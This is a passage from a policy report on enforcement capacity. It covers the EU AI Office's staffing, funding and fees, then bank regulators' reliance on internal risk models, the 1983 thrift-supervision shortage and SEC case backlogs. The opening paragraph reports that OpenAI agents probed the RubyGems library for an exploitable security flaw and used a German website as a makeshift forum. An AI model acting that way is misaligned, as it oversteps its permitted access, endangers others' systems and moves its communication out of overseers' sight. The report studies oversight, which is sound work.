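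It is also unclear what counts as a "serious incident". According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI did not formally report another episode from May, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software library. Independent researchers made the episode public in September and said the agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the library for harmless tasks. The company also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum.

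More staff would have helped with only some of these problems:

| Problem | Would more technical staff solve it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The office had no power to compel developers until August 2 | No | Nothing; the powers now apply |
| The Act may exempt tests of unreleased models | No | A court ruling or a change in the law |
| The threshold for a "serious incident" is unclear | Partly, because they could help write guidance | Clearer law |
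| Developers may not report an incident | Partly, because they could follow up leads | Whistleblowers and outside researchers |
| The office must check the developer's explanation and its repairs | Yes | Full access to records and systems |

The office now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may do more to uncover hidden incidents than a few additional engineers would. But it still needs staff who can understand the reports and check developers' claims, for example by attacking a new test environment that a developer says is secure.

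### How many staff would be enough

Pour Demain, a European think tank, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose AI models. According to Christoph's summary, its report found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for enforcement. Voss had earlier asked for more than 200 people to implement the AI Act.

Pour Demain's target of 160 is fairly modest. The safety and compliance units would have about 111 people after the planned hiring, so they would need another 49 between 2028 and 2030, or about 16 a year. The whole office grew faster than that between late 2024 and mid-2026, adding about 55 people, though not all the new hires were engineers.

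The 2030 deadline is harder to defend. If AI advances as fast as the British institute's directors fear, 100 good staff in 2027 would be more useful than 160 in 2030. Even in 2030, a staff of 160 with only 25 engineers would struggle to repeat developers' tests. A hiring target for evaluators, with its own pay scale, would address the shortage of technical staff more directly than a target for total headcount.

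Money is probably not the main obstacle to reaching 160 posts. If each post costs €150,000 a year, including overheads, the total is €24 million a year. Transformer cites a budget of €46.5 million for the AI Office, though this appears to be a starting budget rather than an annual one.

### The fee that pays for platform supervision

The Commission already charges the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, so this work does not rely on taxpayers. The Commission had more than 100 people enforcing the law in early 2025 and planned to have about 200 by the end of the year. Christoph notes that the team could also draw on years of experience in competition cases.

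The Commission calculates the supervisory fee as follows:

1. It estimates what supervising these services will cost in the coming year.
2. It divides the cost between them, largely in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU.
3. It caps each company's payment at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income, or profit, in the previous year.
4. It spreads any shortfall among companies that have not reached their cap.

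The fee raised about €45 million in its first round in 2023 and about €58 million in the next. Because of the cap, a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that profitable companies therefore paid for the supervision of unprofitable ones.

Meta and TikTok took the Commission to court. On September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set their fees, because the Commission had laid down its method for counting users in those decisions. The law required it to use a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and national governments can block. The court did not reject the principle of a fee. It kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the procedure, and the Commission said it would adopt the necessary act.

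The AI Act has no such fee, and the Commission has not publicly proposed charging one to developers of general-purpose AI models. Taxpayers fund the AI Office through the EU budget, where it competes with farming, research and defence for funding.

The platform fee would not work well for AI because its cap is linked to profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported large net losses, so the cap could exempt two of the companies that need the most supervision, while Google and Meta would still pay. A fee linked to revenue would avoid this. If ten developers split the €24 million cost of 160 staff equally, each would pay €2.4 million, or about 0.02 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

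As in New York, a fee would not by itself solve the hiring problem. A larger team does not guarantee quick penalties either. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million, two years later.

### National authorities

Only the AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. National authorities police most other AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. They can demand documents, test systems and impose fines. The maximum fine for a banned practice is 7 per cent of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

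Governments had until August 2, 2025 to name these authorities and a single point of contact. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list contained contact points for only 8 of the 27 countries. This is a rough measure of readiness, since the list doesn't show which countries have capable officials or engineers.

When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission said the success of enforcement would also depend on governments properly naming and funding their authorities. Governments have more time for the hardest part of the job, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. National authorities can also ask the Scientific Panel for help, but its 60 part-time experts also advise the AI Office and cannot make up for missing staff in 19 countries.

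Small countries may struggle to compete with both AI companies and the Commission for specialists. Christoph cites the EU's data protection law, under which critics say some of the 27 national authorities have too few resources and apply the rules inconsistently. The AI Act requires each government to report every two years on its authorities' money and staff and assess whether both are adequate. Those reports would measure readiness better than the list of contact points, especially if they counted technical staff separately.

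### Reference figures

| Measure | AI Office | Digital Services Act team |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | No clear annual figure; €46.5 million cited as a starting budget | About €58 million from the second round of fees |
| Technical staff | About 20 to 40 in the safety unit (estimated); 71 staff of all kinds in the safety and compliance units | No separate figure; more than 100 staff of all kinds in early 2025 |
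| Top technical pay | About $120,000 in 2025 adverts, before tax advantages | EU pay scale |
| Power to compel | Information, model access, corrective measures and withdrawal; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Information, inspections and corrective measures; fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, through the EU budget | Large platforms and search engines |
| Legal status | Part of the Commission; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Part of the Commission; duties for the largest platforms since August 2023 |

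## Regulators that relied on banks' own risk models

AI regulators are too new to have a long record of relying on developers' own tests, but since the 1990s bank regulators have let large banks calculate how much capital they need using internal risk models, which are the banks' own statistical models of their losses. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its creditors lose anything. A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, so it can lend or trade more with the capital it has.

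### A voluntary bargain

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had legal authority over the brokerage firms inside the big investment banks, but not over the banks as a whole. When a broker calculated its capital, the SEC made it subtract a fixed percentage, called a haircut, from the value of each security it held. Riskier securities had larger haircuts.

In 2004 the SEC gave brokers the option of calculating their haircuts with their own models if their parent companies let the SEC supervise the whole group. The five largest investment banks accepted: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

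Both sides had reasons to agree. In May 2008 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, explained that no law required these banks to have a group-wide supervisor, so the agency needed their consent. The banks needed such a supervisor to avoid restrictions on their European business, and using their own models would reduce the capital they needed. The SEC estimated that haircuts and similar deductions would fall by about 40 per cent on average (Kwak 2012, *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?*). For a broker with $10 billion of capital before deductions and $3 billion of deductions, that would cut the deductions to $1.8 billion and raise its official capital from $7 billion to $8.2 billion, without the broker raising money or selling anything.

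As a safeguard, brokers had to warn the SEC if their capital before haircuts fell below $5 billion, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The SEC also expected each parent company to hold capital equal to at least 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, and a reserve of cash and easily sold securities.

### What the inspector general found

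About 13 people monitored the five banks, according to *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities*, an audit of the programme that the SEC Office of Inspector General published in September 2008. Each bank had a team of three, so some people must have covered more than one bank. They had backgrounds in economics, accounting and finance.

Another seven people were responsible for checking whether the banks' risk controls worked as described, and their office had no head. The SEC began moving this job to them from another office in March 2007, but eighteen months later they had not completed any inspections. The SEC had also admitted four of the five banks to the programme before it finished inspecting them.

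Bear Stearns collapsed in the week of March 10, 2008, when lenders refused to lend to it even against good collateral. JP Morgan bought it with support from the Federal Reserve. By its own figures, which the auditors did not recalculate, Bear had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements throughout. It had about $33 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' equity.

The SEC's monitors knew that Bear's mortgage holdings had grown beyond the bank's internal limits, that its risk managers sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages, and that its reviews of mortgage models were late. They neither made the bank reduce those holdings nor pressed it to raise capital. Bear's traders and risk managers also used different models, so the risk figures that reached the SEC did not match the risks the traders thought they were taking.

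A shortage of staff therefore explains only part of the failure. More inspectors could have finished the inspections, but the monitors already had information that the agency did not act on. The banks' right to leave the programme may have made officials cautious, but the SEC division that ran it replied that it had always believed it could make a bank raise capital or shrink. If it was right, it failed to act on at least some of these problems despite having the information and the power to do so.

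The division called the audit "fundamentally flawed". It complained that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers and that their outside expert had spent only three hours with its staff. It also argued that the international standards were inadequate for everyone, because banks under other regulators had failed too. It compared itself to a builder who puts up a ten-foot levee where the standard requires eight, then faces a fifteen-foot surge.

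This is a good defence against the charge that the SEC caused Bear's collapse, but the inspector general did not make that charge. The defence does little to justify the unfinished inspections, and the division accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

Cox ended the programme the day after the audit came out. He said in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work" because the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme's mandate. The programme also had no banks left to supervise, since Bear Stearns was gone, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to Federal Reserve supervision.

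### Whether the 2004 rule raised leverage

In a popular account of the crisis, the 2004 rule is to blame for letting the banks borrow far more. That account began with Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, who wrote in August 2008 that the old rule had limited a broker's debt to about 12 times its net capital.

The economist Andrew Lo disputes this in a review of books about the crisis (Lo 2012). The limit Pickard described covered only unsecured debt and did not apply to large brokers, which already used a different test based on how much their customers owed them. The 2004 change did not alter either test.

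The GAO's figures for four of the banks support Lo. They show total assets for each dollar of equity at the end of the financial year:

| Bank | 1998 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $34.5 | $21.2 | $23.4 | $26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | $28.4 | $23.9 | $26.2 | $30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | $30.9 | $21.8 | $21.6 | $31.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | $22.5 | $27.5 | $31.7 | $33.4 |

Three of the four had higher leverage in 1998, under the old rule, than in 2006, so they could borrow heavily without the new rule.

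Kwak accepts that the leverage limit stayed the same but argues that the rule could still have mattered. Smaller haircuts left a broker with spare capital, which its parent could use to expand elsewhere. Leverage rose at all four banks between 2004 and 2007. The comparison with 1998 is not reassuring, because the large hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed that year.

Merrill's figures are a reason for caution about the timing. Its leverage was flat until 2006 and jumped in 2007, when mortgage losses reduced its equity. Such losses raise the leverage ratio even if a bank borrows no more. SEC staff also told the GAO that the brokers generally had not used their lower haircuts to take bigger positions. Kwak concludes that the rule may have contributed to higher leverage but that nobody can tell by how much, which seems right.

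### How a model sets a bank's capital

Most countries base their bank capital rules on standards from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors. Its first standard, Basel I, put assets into broad categories with fixed risk weights. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100 per cent, and the basic capital requirement was 8 per cent, so a €100 million loan needed €8 million of capital.

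Basel II let approved banks calculate the weight from their own estimates. Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, list the three main ones: the borrower's probability of default (*PD*), the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default (*LGD*), and the amount outstanding at that point (*EAD*). In simplified notation, the formula for a company loan is

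capital = *EAD* × *LGD* × (*D* − *PD*) × *M*.

*D*, which the formula derives from *PD*, is the default rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. *M* adjusts for the length of the loan. The formula subtracts *PD* because banks are supposed to cover ordinary losses from income and reserves.

As an illustration, take a €100 million company loan with two and a half years to run, on which the bank would lose 45 per cent in a default. Only the bank's estimate of *PD* changes:

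| Estimated chance of default in a year | Default rate in the very bad year | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.0% | €9.2 million |
| 1% | 14.0% | €7.4 million |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | €5.6 million |
| 0.25% | 6.4% | €4.0 million |

If the bank lowers its estimate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it needs about a quarter less capital for the same loan. With the original €7.4 million it could make about a third more loans of this kind. The bank may not have to lie to reach the lower estimate, because modellers choose which years of data to use and how to group borrowers, and several choices may be defensible.

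### German banks' loans

German banks moved to the model-based approach in stages. During the transition, some loans had capital requirements based on the banks' models and others did not, so researchers could compare the two groups.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' models predicted. Loans made under the model-based approach also had higher default and loss rates than the other loans, but significantly lower risk weights.

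The financial crisis began soon after Basel II took effect, so some models would have been too optimistic even if every bank had been honest. Comparing the two groups of loans over the same period removes much of this problem. Banks also charged higher interest rates on the loans made under the model-based approach. This is harder to explain as an honest mistake, because it suggests that they knew those loans were riskier than the models indicated.

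*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), the published version of the study, adds that banks under-reported risk more when they had more to gain from it. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. This may be partly because building a model requires data and specialists, and a large bank can spread that fixed cost over more loans.

### Different banks' estimates for the same borrower

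In a syndicated loan, several banks lend together to one borrower. Each bank separately estimates the chance of default, but the borrower is the same, so differences between the estimates must come from the banks.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates of banks in the same American loan syndicates. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Plosser and Santos still found this pattern after allowing for permanent differences between banks, such as one bank's model being generally more cautious. The pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a lower estimate saves more capital or is harder to challenge. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained the loans' interest rates less well, which suggests that they were less informative about risk.

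The evidence for deliberate under-reporting rests on the link between low estimates and low capital, because disagreement between banks can have other causes. Federal Reserve economists studied nine banks and found that their default estimates for shared loans differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the middle estimate. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace differences to the banks' models and private information as well as their incentives.

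### Under-reported trading risk

Banks measure the risk of their trading with "value at risk", usually the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, examines Basel rules that set the capital charge as a multiple of this figure. The multiple was 3 if losses had exceeded the reported value at risk no more than four times in the past year, and it rose in steps to 4 for ten or more breaches.

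The penalty could be smaller than the gain. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is €100 million, and an honest report leads to a charge of €300 million. If the bank reports €70 million, the charge falls to €210 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it should then have about 13 breaches a year instead of two or three. Those breaches raise the multiple from 3 to 4 and the charge to €280 million, still €20 million below the honest one. The supervisor can also order the bank to repair the model, so most of the deterrence has to come from that threat.

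Researchers can use breaches to compare a bank's estimate with what happened the next day. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that banks had substantially more breaches in the quarter after their equity fell. In their 2014 draft, a fall of one standard deviation in equity, a typical-sized change in their data, led to three times as many breaches. Under-reporting was especially frequent when the whole financial system was under stress, and at banks with large trading operations.

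Breaches would follow losses even at an honest bank, because turbulent markets reduce a bank's equity and also make models based on calmer years fail. To separate this effect from deliberate under-reporting, the researchers used a feature of the Basel rules that makes the expected benefit of under-reporting jump at a particular point. Turbulence alone would not produce a matching jump in breaches. Their results support the view that banks did at least some of the under-reporting to save capital.

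### Incentives and the difficulty of checking

The three studies are good evidence that banks responded to an incentive to report low risk. They are less direct evidence about supervisors, because none compares well-staffed supervisors with poorly staffed ones. But the incentive would matter much less if supervisors reliably caught underreporting. According to *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk (Digest Summary)* (Houben, 2018), regulators usually rely on banks' own figures because the industry is too complex for them to do the analysis themselves.

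Some of the difficulty is statistical, and extra staff cannot remove it. Suppose a bank has 200 similar borrowers and estimates their annual default rate at 0.5 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent. The supervisor should expect two defaults a year instead of the one implied by the bank's estimate. But if defaults are independent, there is still a 40 per cent chance of seeing one or none in a given year. The supervisor needs many years of data, or data from many banks, to show that the estimate is too low.

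More money can help supervisors handle the number of models. A supervisor of 50 banks with 40 models each would have 2,000 models to check. If each check took three people ten weeks, checking them all would take about 1,300 person-years. Even checking each model once every five years would require more than 260 specialists who did nothing else.

The European Central Bank re-examined internal models at 65 large banks in a project that ended in 2021 and included 200 on-site investigations. The resulting corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 per cent, which meant €22 billion of extra capital at the basic 8 per cent requirement. Not all of the shortfall was deliberate, but the supervisor would not have found it by accepting the banks' figures.

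Supervisors can also use a check that takes less work. They already collect different banks' estimates for the same borrower, so they can look for a bank whose estimates are consistently low and send their few specialists there first. In McCarty's model the agency can learn only from the firm it regulates, whereas bank supervisors can test each bank's estimates against the others'. The method fails if every bank makes the same mistake. Before 2008, according to Cox, risk models across American banking left out the possibility of a mortgage collapse on the scale that occurred, so comparing them would not have revealed the danger.

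Expertise may not be the only influence on how strictly supervisors check banks' models. In a review of the research, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) report that banks had less room to exploit their models when their supervisors were more distant. If supervisors lacked only knowledge, distance should give banks more room, because a distant supervisor usually knows less about the bank. The finding fits better with supervisors who are too close to the banks or want to protect national champions. The review notes that national regulators weigh financial stability against the competitiveness of their own banks. That is capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard only if the banks brought it about.

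### The output floor

In December 2017 the Basel Committee responded to doubts about internal models by agreeing on an "output floor". A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with the regulators' standard weights. The total it uses for its capital requirement cannot be lower than 72.5 per cent of the total from the standard weights.

Suppose the standard weights give a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own models give €60 billion. The floor raises the total to €72.5 billion and the basic capital requirement from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. Once a bank is at the floor, it gains nothing by reporting less risk, and the supervisor doesn't have to check any models to ensure this. A bank whose models give €90 billion could still gain by understating its risk until the total fell to €72.5 billion.

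Regulators are phasing in the floor slowly. The EU introduced it at 50 per cent in January 2025, and its schedule raises it to 55 per cent in 2026 and 72.5 per cent in 2030, with temporary relief for some loans. At 55 per cent, it would not affect the bank in the example. British regulators plan to start in January 2027 and reach the full level in 2030.

The United States already has a stricter limit for its largest banks. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, they must meet the standard capital requirement as well as the model-based one, which amounts to a floor of 100 per cent. Those rules may change, because the federal banking agencies proposed new capital requirements on March 19, 2026, according to Columbia Law School's corporate law blog.

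### What simple rules cost

Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability than further refining model-based ones. They favour limits such as a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and ignores estimates of risk. An agency with few specialists can enforce such a limit more easily because it does not have to inspect banks' models of default risk.

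But banks exploit simple rules too. Under Basel I's fixed weights, a mortgage to a borrower with weak finances could carry the same 50 per cent weight as a sound one, according to the GAO. A bank could therefore take more risk, and charge more interest, without holding more capital. The quality of American mortgages fell sharply before the crisis, but the fixed weights did not rise to reflect the added risk. The GAO reported a foreclosure rate of 16 per cent for subprime loans made in 2006, compared with 5 per cent for those made in 2003.

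A leverage limit has a similar weakness. It treats a government bond and a risky loan as equally dangerous, which penalises banks for holding the bond. It also encourages banks to move risks off their balance sheets. The SEC gave these reasons for not imposing such a limit on the five investment banks.

The output floor is a compromise between the two approaches. Banks can still use their models to distinguish safe loans from risky ones, while the standard weights limit the damage if the models are wrong. However, the floor makes honest banks with unusually safe loans hold more capital than their real risks require. It also depends on regulators having a usable standard calculation of their own, and AI regulators do not yet have one for the risks that developers evaluate.

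### Reference figures

| Measure | SEC programme for investment banks, 2004–2008 |
|---|---|
| Annual budget | No separate figure; the SEC asked Congress for dedicated funding after Bear Stearns collapsed |
| Technical staff | About 13 monitors and 7 inspectors for five banks; the SEC planned to expand the whole programme from about 25 people to 40 |
| Top technical pay | No separate figure |
| Power to compel | Capital, reporting and inspection requirements, but only while a bank stayed in the programme |
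| Who paid | The SEC's general budget |
| Legal status | Voluntary programme under SEC rules; ended in September 2008 |

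## What happened when financial supervisors had fewer staff

The closest thing to a direct test of a supervisor shortage came in 1983, when an American savings-bank regulator moved a district office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas, and the office lost nearly all its supervisors. The rules for the banks stayed the same, so researchers could study the effect of losing supervisors.

### The office that moved to Dallas

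Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and mostly made home loans. Twelve Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them, each in its own district. The ninth district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Texas had wanted the district's office moved there since the 1950s, but the Arkansas delegation in Congress blocked the move until its influence declined.

The office moved in September 1983, a few months after the national board approved the plan. The relocation packages were meagre, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its head. Most of the 11 who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

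The district also had examiners, who worked for the national board and checked the thrifts' accounts against the rules. The supervisors had more discretion. They judged the quality of a thrift's loans and managers, and pressed its directors to fix problems. Fewer examiners than supervisors left, but the disruption still cut examinations per thrift by 28 per cent, and many of the rest lasted only part of a day instead of the usual several days. Hiring was slow, partly because the White House budget office had ordered staff cuts. The shortage lasted about two years, until other districts lent 250 people for six weeks of intensive supervision in early 1986.

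Kandrac and Schlusche treated the move as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes one factor for some firms and not others. They compared about 170 federally chartered thrifts in the ninth district with federally chartered thrifts in the rest of the mainland United States, which had the same capital requirements and lending limits. For each outcome they estimated

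effect = (change in the ninth district) − (change elsewhere).

The subtraction removes anything that affected all thrifts equally, such as a national change in interest rates. It is valid only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the move, as they did in the year before it.

The main outcome was the share of thrifts' assets in risky property investments, such as commercial property and construction loans. Congress had recently given thrifts more freedom to make these investments, and most managers had little experience with them.

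| Outcome | Ninth-district thrifts compared with others |
|---|---|
| Risky property investments as a share of assets | 3.5 to 5 percentage points higher on average, and more than 7 by the end of 1985 |
| Total assets | 15% to 21% more growth |
| Reported capital as a share of assets | 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher |
| Capital without accounting devices, as a share of assets | About 1 percentage point lower |

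These effects are large for firms with so little capital. By the mid-1980s the average thrift had capital equal to about 3.5 per cent of its assets, or $3.5 million for a thrift with $100 million of assets. If that thrift made an extra $7 million of risky loans and lost half the money, it would have no capital left.

The capital figures also show the danger of relying on firms' own reports. The thrifts' official capital ratios improved because the rules let them count items such as goodwill and deferred losses as capital, so anyone who read only those ratios would have concluded the thrifts were becoming safer.

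The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the 250 borrowed staff arrived, although they knew little about the local thrifts. Enforcement actions rose by 76 per cent from the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

### Other explanations for the thrifts' behaviour

The most obvious alternative explanation is the falling price of oil, which was important to much of the ninth district's economy. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared thrifts in Arkansas with thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which was in another district. Neither state produced much oil, yet the Arkansas thrifts took more risk after the move. Leaving out Texas, which had a notorious property boom, hardly changed the main results.

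As another check, Kandrac and Schlusche looked at commercial banks, which could make the same kinds of loans as the thrifts but had different supervisors. They matched banks to thrifts by size, capital and type of business, and found no similar rise in risk among banks in the ninth district.

The economist Asaf Manela, who discussed the study at a conference, thought it convincing but raised some doubts (Manela 2018, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*). He suggested that state-chartered thrifts would be a better control group than commercial banks. That would be difficult because most state-chartered thrifts had federal deposit insurance and so depended on the same depleted group of supervisors. His suggestion to compare lenders within the same metropolitan area is more promising.

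Manela also asked whether supervision matters mainly in a crisis, when managers of nearly bankrupt firms gamble because they have little left to lose. Kandrac and Schlusche found evidence against this idea: thrifts with more capital reacted about as strongly as those with less. But the whole industry was weak, so the result may not apply to an industry of healthy firms.

The study's estimates of failures are less certain than its estimates of lending. It measured how strongly risky assets predicted failure in other districts, then applied that relationship to the extra risk in the ninth district. By this calculation, the staff shortage raised a thrift's chance of failure by 5 percentage points, compared with a failure rate of 26 per cent elsewhere. The study estimated that this led to about 24 extra failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion.

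The estimate of 24 extra failures is about 5 per cent of all the district's thrifts, so it appears to depend on state-chartered thrifts having reacted like the federally chartered ones in the main comparison. The same calculation for only the 170 federally chartered thrifts gives eight or nine extra failures.

Failures in the district also cost the insurance fund more, by roughly 30 per cent of the failed thrift's assets. The district's failed thrifts were about three times as likely as failed thrifts elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital level a year before they failed, which suggests that supervisors were slow to close them. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reaches the same conclusions about risk, failures and delay.

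The study is strong evidence that rules restrain firms less without people to apply them. But it is a poor guide to the effect of a 10 per cent budget cut, because the ninth district lost almost all its field staff at once, along with their knowledge of each thrift.

### Banks that receive more attention

Smaller differences in staffing are harder to study, because supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble. Simply comparing banks that get more supervision with those that get less could make supervision look harmful, just as comparing hospital patients with other people could make hospitals look harmful.

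Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the geography of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to get around this problem. The Fed's twelve regional Reserve Banks each supervise the bank holding companies (parent companies of banks) in their district. At the end of 2014, the largest company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion of assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A company with $20 billion would therefore be one of the largest in the St Louis district but a minor one in New York.

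The Fed's confidential time records for 2006 to 2014 show that supervisors spent more than twice as many hours on a company as its size, complexity and riskiness would predict if it was among the five largest in its district or close in size to the fifth. Hirtle and colleagues compared these companies with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts.

The companies with more supervision had 15 to 25 per cent fewer non-performing loans, as a share of all loans. A 20 per cent increase in supervisory hours went with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in the volatility of earnings. That fall made a company safer by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would. The companies with more supervision did not have significantly lower profits or slower growth, which is evidence against the claim that closer supervision makes banks safer only by holding back their business.

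The comparison still assumes that nothing else about being a region's leading bank reduces risk. Hirtle and colleagues could not rule out that such a bank has less competition and more loyal customers, and so more to lose from taking risks.

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used three reasons why a bank might get more or fewer hours that have little to do with its own condition:

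- Other banks in the district may need more attention, which draws staff away.
- A bank may be among the largest in its district.
- Smaller banks in good condition may be due for an examination only every second year.

By one estimate, doubling supervisors' hours at an average bank cut its chance of severe stress in the following year (failure or a failing grade from supervisors) by 2.3 percentage points, from 5.3 per cent to about 3 per cent. For the riskiest banks, the reduction was 8 points. Grades depend on the supervisors' own judgement, but the effect on failure alone was also large.

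The Fed increased its supervisory staff by roughly half after the financial crisis. Using a model, Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if the Fed had already had its 2014 staffing level in 2007, bank distress would have been about 10 per cent lower during the crisis and just after it.

How a supervisor divides its staff also affects risk. After the crisis, the Fed moved staff towards large banks, which reduced risk at those banks but increased it by more at smaller ones. An AI regulator that sends most of its engineers to the largest developer after an incident could face the same trade-off.

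Seven of the eight economists behind these three banking studies worked for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in showing that supervision works. Outsiders cannot easily check the results that rely on its confidential time records. Other researchers' findings are mixed. In his comments, Manela summarises a study he wrote with Gopalan and Kalda, which found that banks took on more debt and more risk of failure after a nearby supervisory office closed. But Agarwal and colleagues, cited by Kandrac and Schlusche, found no link between the number of examiners and how lenient a regulator was.

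### Distance and backlogs at the SEC

Securities regulators mostly look for false statements, and they cannot investigate every suspicious company. Between 1991 and 2001, the number of cases the SEC's enforcement division opened rose by 65 per cent, while its staff grew by 27 per cent.

Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, examined 331 companies that had to lower their past profits because of accounting irregularities between 1997 and mid-2002. Counties more than 100 kilometres from the SEC's headquarters or a regional office were three and a half times as likely as closer counties to have such a correction, after adjusting for where public companies were headquartered.

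Only one of the two explanations concerns resources. Travel takes time and money, so an agency short of both may prefer nearby cases, and distant companies may know this. Consistent with this explanation, the SEC was more likely to investigate companies closer to its offices. The other explanation is that managers near an office hear more about what the SEC is looking for, which would keep them honest even if the agency had plenty of money.

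Location may also matter for other reasons. Companies in New York or Chicago may have better accountants, for example. Office closures are a better test because the regulator moves away from companies that stay where they are. *It is Easy to Be Brave from a Safe Distance* (2017) reports that after the SEC closed offices, insider trading rose at nearby companies compared with similar companies elsewhere.

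These results seem to conflict with Behn, Haselmann and Vig's finding that banks had less room to exploit their risk models when supervisors were further away. Nearby officials' better information may matter more when they are trying to uncover fraud, while their sympathy for the firm may matter more when they have to judge whether a model's assumptions are acceptable.

Backlogs measure a shortage of investigators more directly than distance does. Bonsall, Holzman and Miller (2024), in *Wearing out the Watchdog*, counted the open investigations at each SEC office and examined how the office responded when a company in its area corrected its accounts. An office with a backlog one standard deviation larger was 10.4 per cent less likely to investigate. If it did investigate, it was 19.4 per cent less likely to take enforcement action (figures from their summary, *The Impact of SEC Case Backlog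 on Investigations*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021).

If these two effects multiply, about 28 per cent fewer corrections lead to enforcement (0.896 × 0.806 ≈ 0.72). Busy offices also took longer and obtained smaller penalties. In the deterrence formula, a backlog therefore lowers both the chance of a penalty (*p*) and its size (*F*).

The SEC protected some of its priorities. Offices with backlogs still investigated cases in which executives had sold many of their own shares while the accounts were wrong. But they were less likely to pursue the cases in which shareholders had lost the most, and those cases took longer.

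They were also less likely to investigate companies that had recently lobbied the federal government. This is the most direct evidence here that a staff shortage could help an industry influence its regulator. An overworked official who has to drop some cases may drop those that could cause political trouble. The result does not show that the companies lobbied to avoid investigation, so it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

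Backlogs are not random, because an office may be busy after a wave of fraud in its region, and those cases may differ from others. Bonsall and colleagues also found modest evidence that companies which escaped investigation during busy periods later had worse accounts and lower share returns than companies the SEC investigated in quiet periods.

### Legal powers compared with money and people

A regulator with strong legal powers may have little capacity to use them. In 2006 the economists La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer scored countries' securities regulators partly on their legal powers and independence, and concluded that public enforcement did little to help stock markets grow. The World Bank adopted a similar view.

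Jackson and Roe's *Public and private enforcement of securities laws* (2009) replaced those scores with the number of regulatory staff per million people and the regulator's budget as a share of the economy. Its main sample had staffing figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34. France scored well above average for legal powers, but its regulator's budget was about a third of the average relative to the economy. Canada had nearly 39 regulatory staff per million people, while Spain had just over eight.

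Countries with better-resourced regulators had larger and more active stock markets. Staffing had a statistically significant positive link with market size in 19 of 20 regressions that also included measures of private enforcement, such as disclosure rules and investors' right to sue. Legal powers were a much weaker predictor. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) notes that other studies since 2006 have also contradicted the original finding.

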